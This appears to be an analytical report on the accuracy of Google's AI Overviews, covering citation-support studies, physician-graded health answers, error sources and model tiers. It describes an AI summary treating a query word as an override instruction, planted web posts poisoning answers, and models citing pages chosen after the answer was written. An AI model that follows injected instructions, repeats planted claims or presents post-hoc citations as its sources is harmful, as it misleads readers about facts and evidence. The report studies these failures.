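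Google's own tests show a similar pattern. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory (76.4 against 63.2) and on questions answered with a search tool (83.8 against 63.9). But it scored lower on a test of whether long answers keep to a document supplied with the question (69.0 against 74.2, each with a margin of error of only about two points). This evidence is indirect because neither model is the customised one behind Overviews and the document test doesn't require a model to choose links.

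The missing support may also be on pages that the model read but did not cite. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek for which they had the full list of search results. When the cited pages did not support a claim, they checked the uncited results. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of all claims had support only in the uncited results, depending on the product and the setting. A reader who saw only the cited links might have thought that those claims came from the model's memory. Webb concedes that Overviews, too, may use sources that Google does not show.

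*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a study of Overviews on health questions, suggests a third possibility, that the system may write its answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. The linked page might then not be where the information came from. Researchers call a related fault "post-rationalization", in which the model generates an answer without regard to the documents and then finds one to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a test for this fault on Command R+, a model from Cohere. The researchers pasted statements from the model's answers into other documents and checked whether the model would cite those documents merely because they contained the words.

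Khan and Bhuyan (2026) estimate in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that about one citation in seven is unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three models trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model it was trained from, and one cited slightly less faithfully. This kind of training could make a search product more accurate without making its citations more faithful, although it is not known whether this happened with Gemini 3.

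The fall in support on Oumi's questions was measured, but all these explanations for it are conjecture. Testing the memory explanation would require asking Gemini the same questions with and without search results, a point Agnoli and colleagues make about their own findings. Outsiders can run this test on the public versions of Gemini, but not on the customised version that Google uses for Overviews.

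Even if memory explains the gain in accuracy, relying on it is risky. Amani and colleagues had a model rate the factuality of claims on a scale up to 5. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the attached link supported them. Claims that no search result supported, which may have come from memory, averaged 2.84.

### Why 11% and 56% do not conflict

The two best-known figures on support describe different things. The table sets them side by side, using Oumi's larger February sample.

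| | Xu and colleagues | Webb (Oumi), February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | SimpleQA |
| Overviews checked | 7,491 | 1,609 |
| Claims per Overview | About 13 | About 3 |
| Text that could count as support | Cited pages in full | Linked passages |
| Unsupported claims | 11% | 33% |
| Overviews with at least one | 58% | 57% of those with the right answer |

The studies found unsupported claims in nearly the same share of Overviews, but this is a coincidence. Claims were unsupported three times as often in Oumi's study, but the Overviews it checked contained far fewer claims.

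Several differences in method push in that direction. Oumi compared the claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a fact elsewhere on the page did not count as support. It also seems to have judged whole sentences. If the cited pages had confirmed the NFL Draft's dates and city but not its venues, the whole opening sentence would have failed. The Grok model would have passed the claim about the dates and city and failed the one about the venues. Claims that the Grok model labeled "vague" also counted as supported, though a stricter judge might have rejected some.

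The questions probably matter too. News sites publish many articles about a trending subject, and most of them repeat the main facts, but there may be only one page that names the winner of an obscure award in 2010.

### How strict is HallOumi?

Oumi's figures on support all depend on HallOumi++, an unreleased model that only Oumi can test. Agnoli and colleagues used the public version of HallOumi and compared it with human coders on 100 statements from Overviews. The model and the coders agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the human coder found support on the cited page and HallOumi did not.

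The coders judged 67 of the statements supported, and HallOumi labelled 51 of those (76.1%) as supported. It also wrongly labelled as supported three of the 33 statements (9.1%) that the coders judged unsupported. We can use these rates to estimate the true share of supported claims, *s*, because the share HallOumi reports should be 0.761*s* + 0.091(1 − *s*). Oumi reported 67%, which gives *s* = 86%. Unsupported claims would then fall from 33% to about 14%, close to the 11% in the other study.

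The effect on whole Overviews is larger, because one wrongly rejected claim is enough to fail an Overview. If a judge wrongly rejects 24% of supported claims, an Overview whose three claims are all supported has a 56% chance of failing. With an error rate like that, Oumi could have reported 56% even if nearly every claim had a source.

There are good reasons not to apply this correction mechanically. HallOumi++ is newer than the model Agnoli and colleagues tested, and Oumi describes it as more accurate. They ran the public version in a compressed form, on health answers that they divided into paragraphs and bullet points. Only one person judged each of the 100 statements, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. Webb reports a much better result from Oumi's hand check, with error rates of 0% and about 3%. At a 3% error rate, checking three supported claims would produce a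 false alarm less than 10% of the time. But the hand check covered only 25 Overviews, and Oumi was testing its own product.

Oumi's 56% is therefore probably too high, though nobody can yet estimate well by how much. The rise from 37% is harder to dismiss, since a judge that is equally strict in both rounds would not create a rise by itself. But if Gemini 3 rewords its sources more freely than Gemini 2 did, a strict judge would reject more claims that a person would accept, which could produce a rise. Human coders could check this by reading the 158 pairs of Overviews alongside the linked passages, which would take a small team a few days.

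## How reliable are the answers to health questions?

Google's AI Overviews on health leave out much of what a doctor would include, and some give advice that doctors warn against. In the largest test so far, from September 2026, the Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points under marking schemes written by physicians. Most of the lost points were for missing information rather than false statements. There is little evidence that these answers have injured patients, but hardly anyone can collect such evidence.

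### How physicians' rubrics work

Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test built from 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good answer should contain and which mistakes it should avoid. Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer gains seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. On another question, an answer loses eight points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose.

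The score is the sum of these points divided by the most an answer could have earned. Suppose someone with a cold asks about taking leftover antibiotics. A hypothetical rubric might give seven points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viruses, eight for listing symptoms that need a doctor, and five for suggesting rest and fluids, and subtract eight for suggesting a dose of the antibiotics. An Overview that only explains that antibiotics don't treat viruses gets 7 out of 20, or 35%, although everything in it is true. An Overview that covers all three points and then suggests a dose gets 12 out of 20, or 60%. The more dangerous answer scores higher, so a rubric score is a poor measure of safety on its own.

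The researchers sent 3,611 of the questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. They left out conversations in other languages, administrative tasks such as writing up a patient's notes, and questions too vague to answer. An Overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions, a much higher rate than Xu and colleagues found for trending health queries. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, then checked each Overview against every item in its rubric, a total of 41,180 checks.

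### Missing information and listed errors

The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs that a physician would expect to mention. An answer earns accuracy points by including correct statements, so omissions lower that score too. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost and stated errors for 11%, or about five of the 46 percentage points lost.

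Two other results are reassuring. Of the 413 Overviews on possible emergencies, 94.9% included advice to get care with appropriate urgency. HealthBench's general criterion, "no factually incorrect information", applied to 861 Overviews, and 93.4% of them met it.

But the general item misses many inaccurate or potentially harmful claims. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had listed at least one specific claim of this kind, and 22.2% of the Overviews on those questions contained one. One listed claim was that a patient taking a drug that can become toxic within days should have blood levels checked every two weeks. Among Overviews that had passed the general item, 28% contained a listed claim.

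The 22.2% covers only Overviews for questions where physicians had listed errors to look for. It amounts to about 460 Overviews, or 13% of all those graded, but Overviews for the other questions may contain mistakes that nobody anticipated. Physicians may also have listed errors mainly for questions where they expected them.

The results varied with what HealthBench meant each question to test. The clinical score in this table combines accuracy and completeness.

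| What the question tests | Clinical score | Overviews with a listed error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | 62.0% | 13.0% of 146 |
| Handling uncertain evidence | 47.1% | 27.5% of 625 |
| Matching the reader's expertise | 39.3% | 23.7% of 333 |
| Giving enough detail | 36.3% | 35.4% of 161 |
| Working with health data | 35.8% | 16.4% of 55 |
| Noticing missing context | 35.2% | 14.3% of 335 |
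| Adapting to local conditions | 19.5% | 18.3% of 410 |

Overviews do best on emergencies, where much of the right answer is to get help immediately. They make listed errors most often on questions that need a detailed answer. The test's design may partly explain the lowest clinical score. The questions behind that score call for advice that fits local guidelines, often outside the United States, but the researchers set Google's location to the United States for every search.

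### Chat questions in a search box

HealthBench questions are much longer than ordinary searches. The median was 31 words, and about two in five consisted of several messages from one conversation, which the researchers joined together. When they repeated the analysis on 1,714 single messages of no more than 44 words, the clinical score was 39.6%, compared with 39.3% before, so the joined conversations did not cause the low scores. But a 40-word question is still long for Google, and the results may not apply to short searches such as "baby acne how long".

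The physicians wrote their rubrics for chatbot answers, which were slightly longer than the Overviews' average of 283 words. Longer Overviews scored a little better, which suggests that Overviews lost some points for being short. Overviews scored 76.7% on questions whose rubrics had two or three items, but only 35.7% on those with eight or more. The short rubrics relied more on general items that HealthBench uses for many questions, and Overviews met 91% of those, compared with 43% of the items written for a single question. A low score can therefore result from a long rubric as well as from a poor answer.

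On the available evidence, GPT-4.1 is a reasonable grader. Its agreement with physicians' judgments scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.68 for physicians' agreement with one another. But that comparison covered only the general items, which make up 15% of the items in this study. The 22.2% figure depends on items specific to one question, and the researchers lacked the clinical training to check how GPT-4.1 marked them.

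Agnoli and colleagues also did not grade the ordinary search results against the rubrics. A page from the Mayo Clinic or the NHS would also miss many points that a physician wants in a reply to one person's question. The Overviews scored slightly higher on accuracy than the chatbots in HealthBench's original test, which are about two years older, but lower on completeness than the best of those chatbots. The researchers recommend hiding Overviews when a question is too complex or risky. Their results support the view that an Overview is not enough on its own, but cannot show that readers would learn more from the links below it.

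### Fewer citations on riskier questions

The links did little to make up for these gaps. After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a checkable citation, with a margin of error of about 12 points. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Across both groups, the links supported only about two in five statements. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

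This is far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found, partly because Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to the particular paragraph or bullet point, not every page the Overview cited. The stricter rule better reflects what a reader would find by clicking the nearest link. The health questions were also more complex, and support was somewhat lower for questions with longer rubrics.

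Overviews had no citations for 6.4% of the low-risk questions and 17.6% of the high-risk ones, which the researchers defined as possible emergencies and questions where leaving out detail could be dangerous. Much of this difference comes from length, since the questions that got no citations averaged 74 words and the others 41. Among the shorter single messages, which people might actually type, the rates were 4.3% for low-risk questions and 7.5% for high-risk ones.

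An Overview's clinical score was essentially unrelated to the share of its statements that had support (the correlation was 0.01), and Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, so readers can't pick out the better answers by looking for links. This fits the suggestion that Gemini answers partly from memory. A simpler possible explanation is that the clinical score mostly measures what an Overview leaves out, while support is measured only on what it says. Mistakes by the two automated judges would also hide a weak relationship.

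### When the Overview and the snippet disagree

The best evidence on everyday searches comes from questions about baby care and pregnancy. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues tested 1,508 such queries. They took 1,037 from a public collection of Bing searches and made the other 471 by wording 157 yes-or-no questions in three ways, such as "can infants have juice?" and "is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" In April 2025, Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of the queries.

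On 322 results pages, Google showed both an Overview and a featured snippet, an older format that quotes a single web page. In the study's best-known finding, human coders judged the two inconsistent on about a third of these pages, but most of the conflicts were mild.

| Relation between Overview and snippet | Share of 322 pages |
|---|---|
| Consistent | 67.7% |
| Different numbers, such as ages or durations | 18.7% |
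| Different conditions, emphasis or level of risk | 11.8% |
| Direct contradiction, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% |

The direct contradictions came from about six pages. In one, the Overview described lunch meat as generally safe in pregnancy and recommended heating it, while the snippet said it was not safe. In another, the Overview warned that feta could be dangerous, while the snippet listed it among safe dairy foods. Feta from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage, so a reader who saw only the snippet would have missed a serious risk.

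Some of the numerical conflicts hardly count as conflicts. One Overview gave six months as the age when most babies can start eating cereal, while the snippet listed cereal among the foods a child can eat by seven or eight months, and both can be true. Hu and colleagues did not judge which answer was medically right, so the 33% is not an error rate for Overviews. Still, many parents who read both boxes have to work out whether the difference matters.

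The coders also found that 89.4% of the Overviews had no advice to consult a health professional, compared with 92.8% of snippets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice. It matters more in an answer about medicines in pregnancy than in one about how long baby acne lasts, which may be fine without it. The finding is compatible with the 94.9% that Agnoli and colleagues found for emergencies, because Google's system could be good at recognising an emergency and still leave out routine advice to ask a midwife.

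Google filters some of what its system writes. Hu and colleagues found 157 Overviews in the code of results pages that Google had generated but hidden from readers. These were worse than the visible ones. Sixteen percent were largely irrelevant to the question, compared with about 1% of visible Overviews, and only 31% agreed with the snippet. Several contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. The filter seems to catch many of the worst answers, but an answer about lunch meat that is relevant and sounds sensible can pass it.

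### The Guardian's investigation and the liver tests

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into health Overviews, working with the Patient Information Forum, a British membership body for organisations that produce health information. One Overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and warned that it could increase patients' risk of dying, according to HT World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Search Engine Journal reported that Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind described some answers on psychosis and eating disorders as "very dangerous advice".

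Another Overview listed a Pap test among the tests for vaginal cancer when The Eve Appeal, a gynaecological cancer charity, searched for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests". A Pap test is a form of cervical screening that looks for cell changes before cancer develops, and it does not test for vaginal cancer. The Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries* reports that the charity got different answers from different sources when it repeated the search.

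The liver tests became the best-known example. When asked for the normal range, Google gave a list of numbers with little context and did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The charity British Liver Trust (2026) objected that the figures could differ drastically from what doctors consider normal. Vanessa Hebditch, its communications director, added in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* that people with serious liver disease can have normal results and still need care. The Overviews did not include this warning.

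Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. Google did not identify those instances. The reply may be fair for some of the numbers in the liver answers, if Google copied them correctly from a reputable page. But it doesn't answer Hebditch's objection, because a sick person can still read a table of correct numbers and conclude that nothing is wrong. It also doesn't justify the answer about the Pap test, which was factually wrong.

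Google then withdrew the Overviews for two wordings of the question about normal ranges, one mentioning liver "blood tests" and the other liver "function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that neither search still produced one. But slightly different wordings, such as "lft reference range", still produced Overviews, and Google said it was reviewing them.

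The charities had raised their concerns well before the newspaper did. The British Liver Trust noticed the problem with liver tests in early 2025, and the Patient Information Forum and its partners presented a report on health Overviews to Google that July. At the end of January 2026 the trust welcomed Google's changes but still asked for links to NHS advice, priority for verified British sources and clear disclaimers. Later in the year the forum gathered support for an open letter asking the British government for a national framework, as it explains in *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*.

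Google still provides AI summaries for health questions in general. McPhee (2026) reported in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* that in August 2026 these summaries were still extensive enough to take traffic from charities' websites. A month later, Agnoli and colleagues got an Overview for nearly every question they asked.

### Little evidence of injured patients

None of these studies or news reports identifies a patient who was injured after following an Overview. The charities and clinicians describe harm that could happen, and their reasoning is often convincing, but it is weaker evidence than an actual case.

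The closest to direct evidence is a survey of 62 health organisations in Patient Information Forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* (2025). Almost half had seen inaccuracies in Overviews on their own subject, and nearly one in ten (about six organisations) had evidence that misinformation in Overviews had affected their users. The published summary doesn't describe the effects, which could range from a worried call to a helpline to a missed treatment. More than six in ten had lost website visitors since Overviews arrived, so the organisations that replied may have been those with the most to complain about.

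The forum also cites a 2026 report by the health technology company Philips in which seven in ten clinicians had needed to correct AI-generated misinformation. That figure isn't limited to Overviews, and it is based on mistakes that clinicians caught, so it is better evidence that people encounter wrong answers than that they are harmed by them.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the answers are harmless. Menczer argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) that when AI guidance hurts someone, there is no record outside the company's platform, no channel for reporting it and no way for independent researchers to measure the consequences. The liver example shows how easily a case could go unrecorded. Many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage. If one of them reads that a result is normal and skips the follow-up appointment,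 a doctor may eventually record a late diagnosis, but probably not the search that led to it.

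## Where in the process do the errors arise?

An AI search summary can go wrong at any step between the query and the finished text. Google's system may misinterpret the query, choose poor pages, misread good ones, or confuse two people with the same name. Some of these faults lie in the language model and others in the search engine that supplies its pages, so they need different fixes. There are documented cases of each, but no published study appears to have counted how many errors come from each step.

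### Misunderstood queries

On 22 May 2026, people who typed "disregard" into Google to find out what it meant got a chatbot's reply in the AI Overview: "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh" (Android Authority, *Google's AI Overviews are so confused*, 2026). Searches for "ignore", "forget", "remember", "start" and "finished" caused similar problems, and adding "definition" to the search did not help.

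A language model receives the search and Google's instructions as one stretch of text and has to distinguish between them. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said on a podcast in June that Google had been extending its definitions to many more words and languages, and that the system had treated a word it was supposed to define as a command. Google fixed the bug, according to PPC Land, but a similar fault soon appeared with whole phrases. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) describes a Reddit user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got an answer that seemed flirtatious.

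Those answers are obviously wrong, but an answer based on a false premise is harder to catch because it fits the question. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes what happened when someone asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. Perplexity and Arc, another AI search engine, confidently described the theory, with graphs and worthless references. A one-sided question can cause a milder version of this problem. When someone searched for "beneficial effects of nicotine", Google's AI listed better mood, better concentration and a smaller appetite.

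At least some of these examples come from a University of Washington report from February 2024, before AI Overviews launched, so they are weak evidence about today's products. But the conditions for such errors still exist. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, reports that Google often shows an Overview even when it can't match the query to any specific page. The Overview may sensibly suggest that a string of random letters was a typo, but if the query is about an invented theory, the model has no page it could use to correct the mistake.

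### Choosing the sources

Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. This is probably because of query fan-out, in which Google runs related searches in the background and draws on their results too. The missing domains were slightly more credible than the other cited domains (0.757 against 0.724 on the scale from 0 to 1), and 3.4% of the links to them led to social media, video sites or forums, compared with 18.5% of the links to the others.

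Three studies have compared all the cited sources with the ordinary results, and they seem to disagree.

| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 11,372 queries, mostly from public collections, in up to 243 countries | Trending US queries | 3,611 health questions |
| Date | October 2024 to November 2025 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
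| Compared with | First page of results | Every link on the first page | Top five results, without videos |
| Measure | Site's credibility, high or low | Site's credibility, from 0 to 1 | Six yes-or-no criteria for each page |
| Overviews' sources | Less credible | More credible | Worse on four criteria, level on two |

The last two studies conflict much less than they appear to. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the first page had about 32 links on average, and half of them led to social media, video sites or forums, many of which have low scores. The Overviews' sources scored 0.11 higher than the page as a whole, but only 0.03 higher than the first ten links. They scored 0.006 lower than the first five links and 0.037 lower than the top link.

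Agnoli and colleagues used the top five results, so a small lead for the ordinary results is roughly what one would expect from the other study. The differences they found were also small, at most a fifth of a standard deviation. The top five is also the fairer comparison, because earlier research suggests that people rarely read further down. Overviews therefore cite sources about as good as those people would otherwise have read, though slightly worse for health.

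Health probably came out worse because Google's ordinary ranking has particularly strict rules for the subject and favours government and academic sites, which makes it hard to beat. Overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline. The six criteria include whether a page names a qualified author, gives its references and discloses its funding. These are signs of a well-documented page, but such a page can still be wrong, and the Overviews' clinical scores were almost unrelated to the criteria (the correlations were −0.05 and 0.10 for the two sets).

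The health comparison may understate how often Overviews cite the top search results. *Google Plays Dumb*, a report by Nozzle, a company that sells search data, describes Google giving odd results to rank trackers, which are programs that search automatically for marketers. For "easy strawberry jam", Google showed an Overview with a jam recipe above results about a television series called *Easy*. From 16 September 2026, this affected up to two fifths of the results pages in Nozzle's data each day. Agnoli and colleagues collected their results pages through an automated service between 16 and 18 September. If Google treated that service in the same way, their figure of 44.4% for the share of top five results cited in Overviews is too low. However, nobody has shown that it did, and their ordinary results included many government and academic health sites, which suggests that most of those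 results were on the right subject.

The result from Aral and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the others. They took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets and other sites, and those ratings covered only about a fifth of the links. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) objects to the site's grading method. One of its ratings combines factual reporting with political bias, traffic and the level of freedom in the outlet's country, so a careful newspaper can lose points because it operates under a repressive government.

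But the choice of rating can't explain the whole difference. When Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's narrower score for factual reporting, Overviews still scored higher than the full page. The remaining difference may come from the date, because Google has changed its models since 2025, or from the queries, because old collections of questions have little in common with a week of sports news. Running the same queries with the same measure at both dates would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

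### Reading the pages

Sometimes Google finds the right page and the Overview is still wrong. The Decoder reports that when Google was asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found a suitable tourism website, but the Overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. Goldsboro is also on the Neuse, so the model probably picked the wrong one of two nearby rivers.

Aral and colleagues also recount a more serious case. According to Google's AI search, studies had linked having an abortion to a fourfold risk of infection and 2.4 times the risk of haemorrhage after birth. The study it referred to had found these risks in women who had decided *against* an abortion. Because only the group was wrong, a reader who searched the study for "2.4" would have found the figure there.

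The wrong answer about Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame may be another reading error, or the model may have received text that didn't include his name. The Overview linked to the website that lists him, but the model receives only short extracts, and one could easily have left him out because the list has 165 inductees, according to the New York Times article. If so, the model's mistake was to infer from an incomplete extract that he wasn't on the list.

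### Pages that disagree

The Overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, 1987. The linked Wikipedia page contained both that year and the right one, but the Overview didn't mention the conflict.

Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the day after it happened, in May 1986. That could have settled the date, since a newspaper report from the time is better evidence than an undated line in an encyclopaedia. Failing that, the Overview could have given both years. Reid told the podcast that Overviews are designed to present several points of view on contested questions, according to PPC Land. That may work for a political dispute, where the pages themselves include the disagreement, but two pages with different dates usually don't refer to each other, so the model has to detect the conflict.

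Aral and colleagues recommend that search companies put a badge on claims that reputable sources disagree about. This would help with the 1.4% of claims that Xu and colleagues labelled "ambiguous", but not with mistakes that every page repeats.

### Facts about someone else

An Overview can also be false even when every page is right and the model has copied each fact correctly. This happens when the model merges two people or firms with similar names, an error Forrester (2026) calls "entity conflation" in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*.

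Brindlecote Roofing in Leeds and Brindlecote Roofs in Bristol are two invented firms. In this example, a court fined the Bristol firm in 2023 for unsafe work. Someone in Leeds searches for "Brindlecote Roofing reviews". The search engine looks for pages that match these words, so it finds the Leeds firm's website and a news report about the fine. The model then writes: "Brindlecote Roofing is a family business in Leeds. In 2023 a court fined the company for unsafe work."

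The first sentence is true, and the second was true in the news report, where "the company" meant the firm in Bristol. In the Overview, the same words refer to the firm in Leeds. Putting the two sentences together creates a false statement that no source made. In a list of links, the two firms would have stayed on separate pages, each with its own address and town, and a reader could have noticed that there were two. The Munich publishers' case, covered in a later section, involved this kind of false combination.

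Tests of citations can easily miss such errors. The model that Xu and colleagues used replaced words such as "she" or "the company" with full names, so the second sentence would become "A court fined Brindlecote Roofing for unsafe work in 2023". A checker that compared this with the news report might well pass it, because the names are nearly identical and everything else matches. If two people have exactly the same name, the error is even harder to detect. The 11% of claims that the study found unsupported therefore probably omits some of the errors that most harm the people concerned.

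### Thin and planted material

Overviews are most vulnerable to bad sources on subjects that few people have written about. For a popular question, one unreliable page competes with hundreds of reliable ones. The satirical article about eating rocks had hardly any competing pages, and a false claim that someone publishes about themselves has hardly any either.

Thomas Germain, co-host of a BBC technology podcast, tested this with a blog post saying he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google named him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited the made-up victory, according to the New York Times article. A Google spokesperson replied that the company's protections keep out the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do".

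People look up strangers they have met online. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes a man from Oregon who, according to the FBI, pretended to be an injured player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. The FBI alleges that he and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women, much of it through fake investments. Some of the women became suspicious and searched for him. A court document states that, because of his false social media posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a 49ers player.

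He also seems to have used the error as evidence. In a post he later deleted, he shared screenshots of an Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team. The Overview was repeating his own claims, but they looked independently confirmed because Google had stated them.

It is unclear how much the Overviews contributed to the alleged fraud. Dupré does not report how many of the women saw one, or whether any sent money because of it. At least one woman who went on a date with the alleged fraudster did not believe his story, according to CBS News' *Woman who went on date with alleged 49ers fraudster*. He may have written the posts only for the women, without expecting Google's system to pick them up.

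The case shows why false claims about little-known people are hard to catch. Hardly anyone writes a page saying that a particular man does not play for a team, so a system that summarises what it finds about his name will find mostly what he wrote himself. To get the answer right, it would have to check the 49ers' published list of players and infer from his absence that he does not play for them, the same kind of inference that went wrong with Yo-Yo Ma.

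Overviews also often cite sites where anyone can post. Xu and colleagues found that YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five most-cited sites and together received about 13% of all citations. In Oumi's test, Facebook was the second most-cited site and Reddit the fourth. Pages on these sites are poor evidence of who somebody is, though they are often the best source for how a product works in daily use.

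### How many errors come from each stage?

Xu and colleagues come closest to counting where errors arise, because they labelled the 10,816 unsupported claims they found. Of these, 63% were missing from the cited pages, 24% contradicted a cited page, and for 13% the cited pages conflicted with one another. If these proportions are roughly right, outright misreading accounts for perhaps a quarter of the unsupported claims.

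But the labels describe how a claim relates to the cited pages, and a single label can cover several causes. A claim missing from the cited pages, for example, may come from the model's memory or from a page that Google read but did not cite. The labels also leave out every error that the Overview copied from a bad page, such as the advice about glue on pizza.

It can be hard to tell which step caused even a single error. When an Overview stated that there were no credible reports of Hulk Hogan's death above a headline about it, the ranking system had clearly found the article. Google may not have passed the article to the model, or may have passed only an extract that didn't make the death clear enough. The model may also have received the right extract and failed to use it. Only Google can tell which happened, because outsiders see the links and the finished text but not the extracts given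 to the model.

Researchers could still start by comparing each wrong answer that Oumi found in February with the pages it cites. This would at least separate answers that repeat a source's error from answers that contradict an accurate source.

### What a better model could repair

A better model should make fewer mistakes in interpreting what it reads, such as treating a word to define as a command, choosing the wrong river, or applying a risk to the wrong group of women. In each of these cases, the system had the information it needed or could easily have found it. Some of the examples are old enough that newer models may no longer make the same mistakes.

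Errors caused by conflicting pages and merged identities can be partly fixed. A more capable model could notice that one roofing firm is in Leeds and the other in Bristol, or that Wikipedia gives two different years for the same event, but only if the extracts include those details. If Google passes on a sentence about a fine without the name of the town, even the best available model can't tell which firm the court fined. Fixing that would mean supplying longer extracts or letting the model open the whole page, which takes more time and computing power for every search.

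Google's ranking system largely determines which pages are chosen, so a new model would not necessarily improve the selection, although one that runs better follow-up searches might find better pages. Planted material is the hardest case because a false page can be clear, consistent and well written, and if it is the only page on its subject, a closer reading will not expose it. A cautious model could detect that every source for a claim leads back to the same person, and state that it found no independent confirmation. Otherwise Google would have to show no Overview for such searches, as it already tries to do when it lacks confidence in the answer.

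## How much do model tier and reasoning matter?

Google probably writes most AI Overviews with a fast, cheap model that does little reasoning, though it publishes too little for outsiders to be sure. A larger or slower model might make fewer mistakes, but no published test appears to measure the difference in a search product. The closest evidence comes mostly from tests without search. In those tests, how often a model guesses seems to depend more on its training than on its size.

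A model's tier is its place in its maker's range. Google has long called its smaller, faster Gemini models Flash and its larger ones Pro. It names the Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. Hydrogen succeeds Flash, and Argon, Carbon and Neon cost more. Reasoning is text that a model generates to work through a question before answering, and developers can choose how much. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* lists four reasoning settings for that model, from minimal to high.

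### Which model writes the answer?

In 2025 Google described the model behind Overviews only as a customised version of Gemini. Reports conflict on when Google began sending the most difficult Overview questions to Gemini 3. Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* dates the change to November 2025. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026) reports that Google had edited its November announcement to cover only AI Mode, and that Overviews followed in mid-January.

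Robby Stein of Google wrote then that Search would send the toughest questions to its "frontier model" and keep using faster models for simpler tasks. This applied only to English-language searches by people who paid for a Pro or Ultra subscription. The same hard question could therefore go to different models depending on whether the person asking was a subscriber.

Later that month Google made Gemini 3 the default for Overviews worldwide, but did not specify Flash or Pro in its announcement, *Just ask anything*. The Decoder infers that Search was probably running a Flash version when Oumi tested it in February. That is plausible because Oumi's program used an ordinary browser and Google had announced Pro only for subscribers. SimpleQA's short questions also may not have counted as complex.

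The record for AI Mode is clearer. Gemini 3 Flash became its default in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Gemini 3 Flash the default for search*, and Google replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Southern's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (2026) reports that Hydrogen took over in November and that Google also uses it for the hardest Overview questions, so another model, presumably a cheaper one, writes the rest of the Overviews.

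Subscribers can choose stronger models in AI Mode. *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that they got Argon in October and Neon on 3 December. Google also removed the model's name from the top of the AI Mode page in November, according to *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026). This makes it harder to see which model is answering, so researchers have one less way to record which model they tested.

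### The price of a better answer

AI companies charge outside developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists Hydrogen at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, and reasoning counts as output. Carbon costs $4 for input and $20 for output before a launch discount, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models.

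Suppose an Overview needs 4,000 tokens of instructions and extracts, and its text is 400 tokens long, or about 300 words. Suppose also that Google shows one on 13.7% of its five trillion searches a year, the share Xu and colleagues found for trending queries. Google would then show 685 billion Overviews a year.

| Model | Reasoning | Price of one Overview | Price of 685 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
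| Hydrogen | Almost none | 0.9 cents | $6.2 billion |
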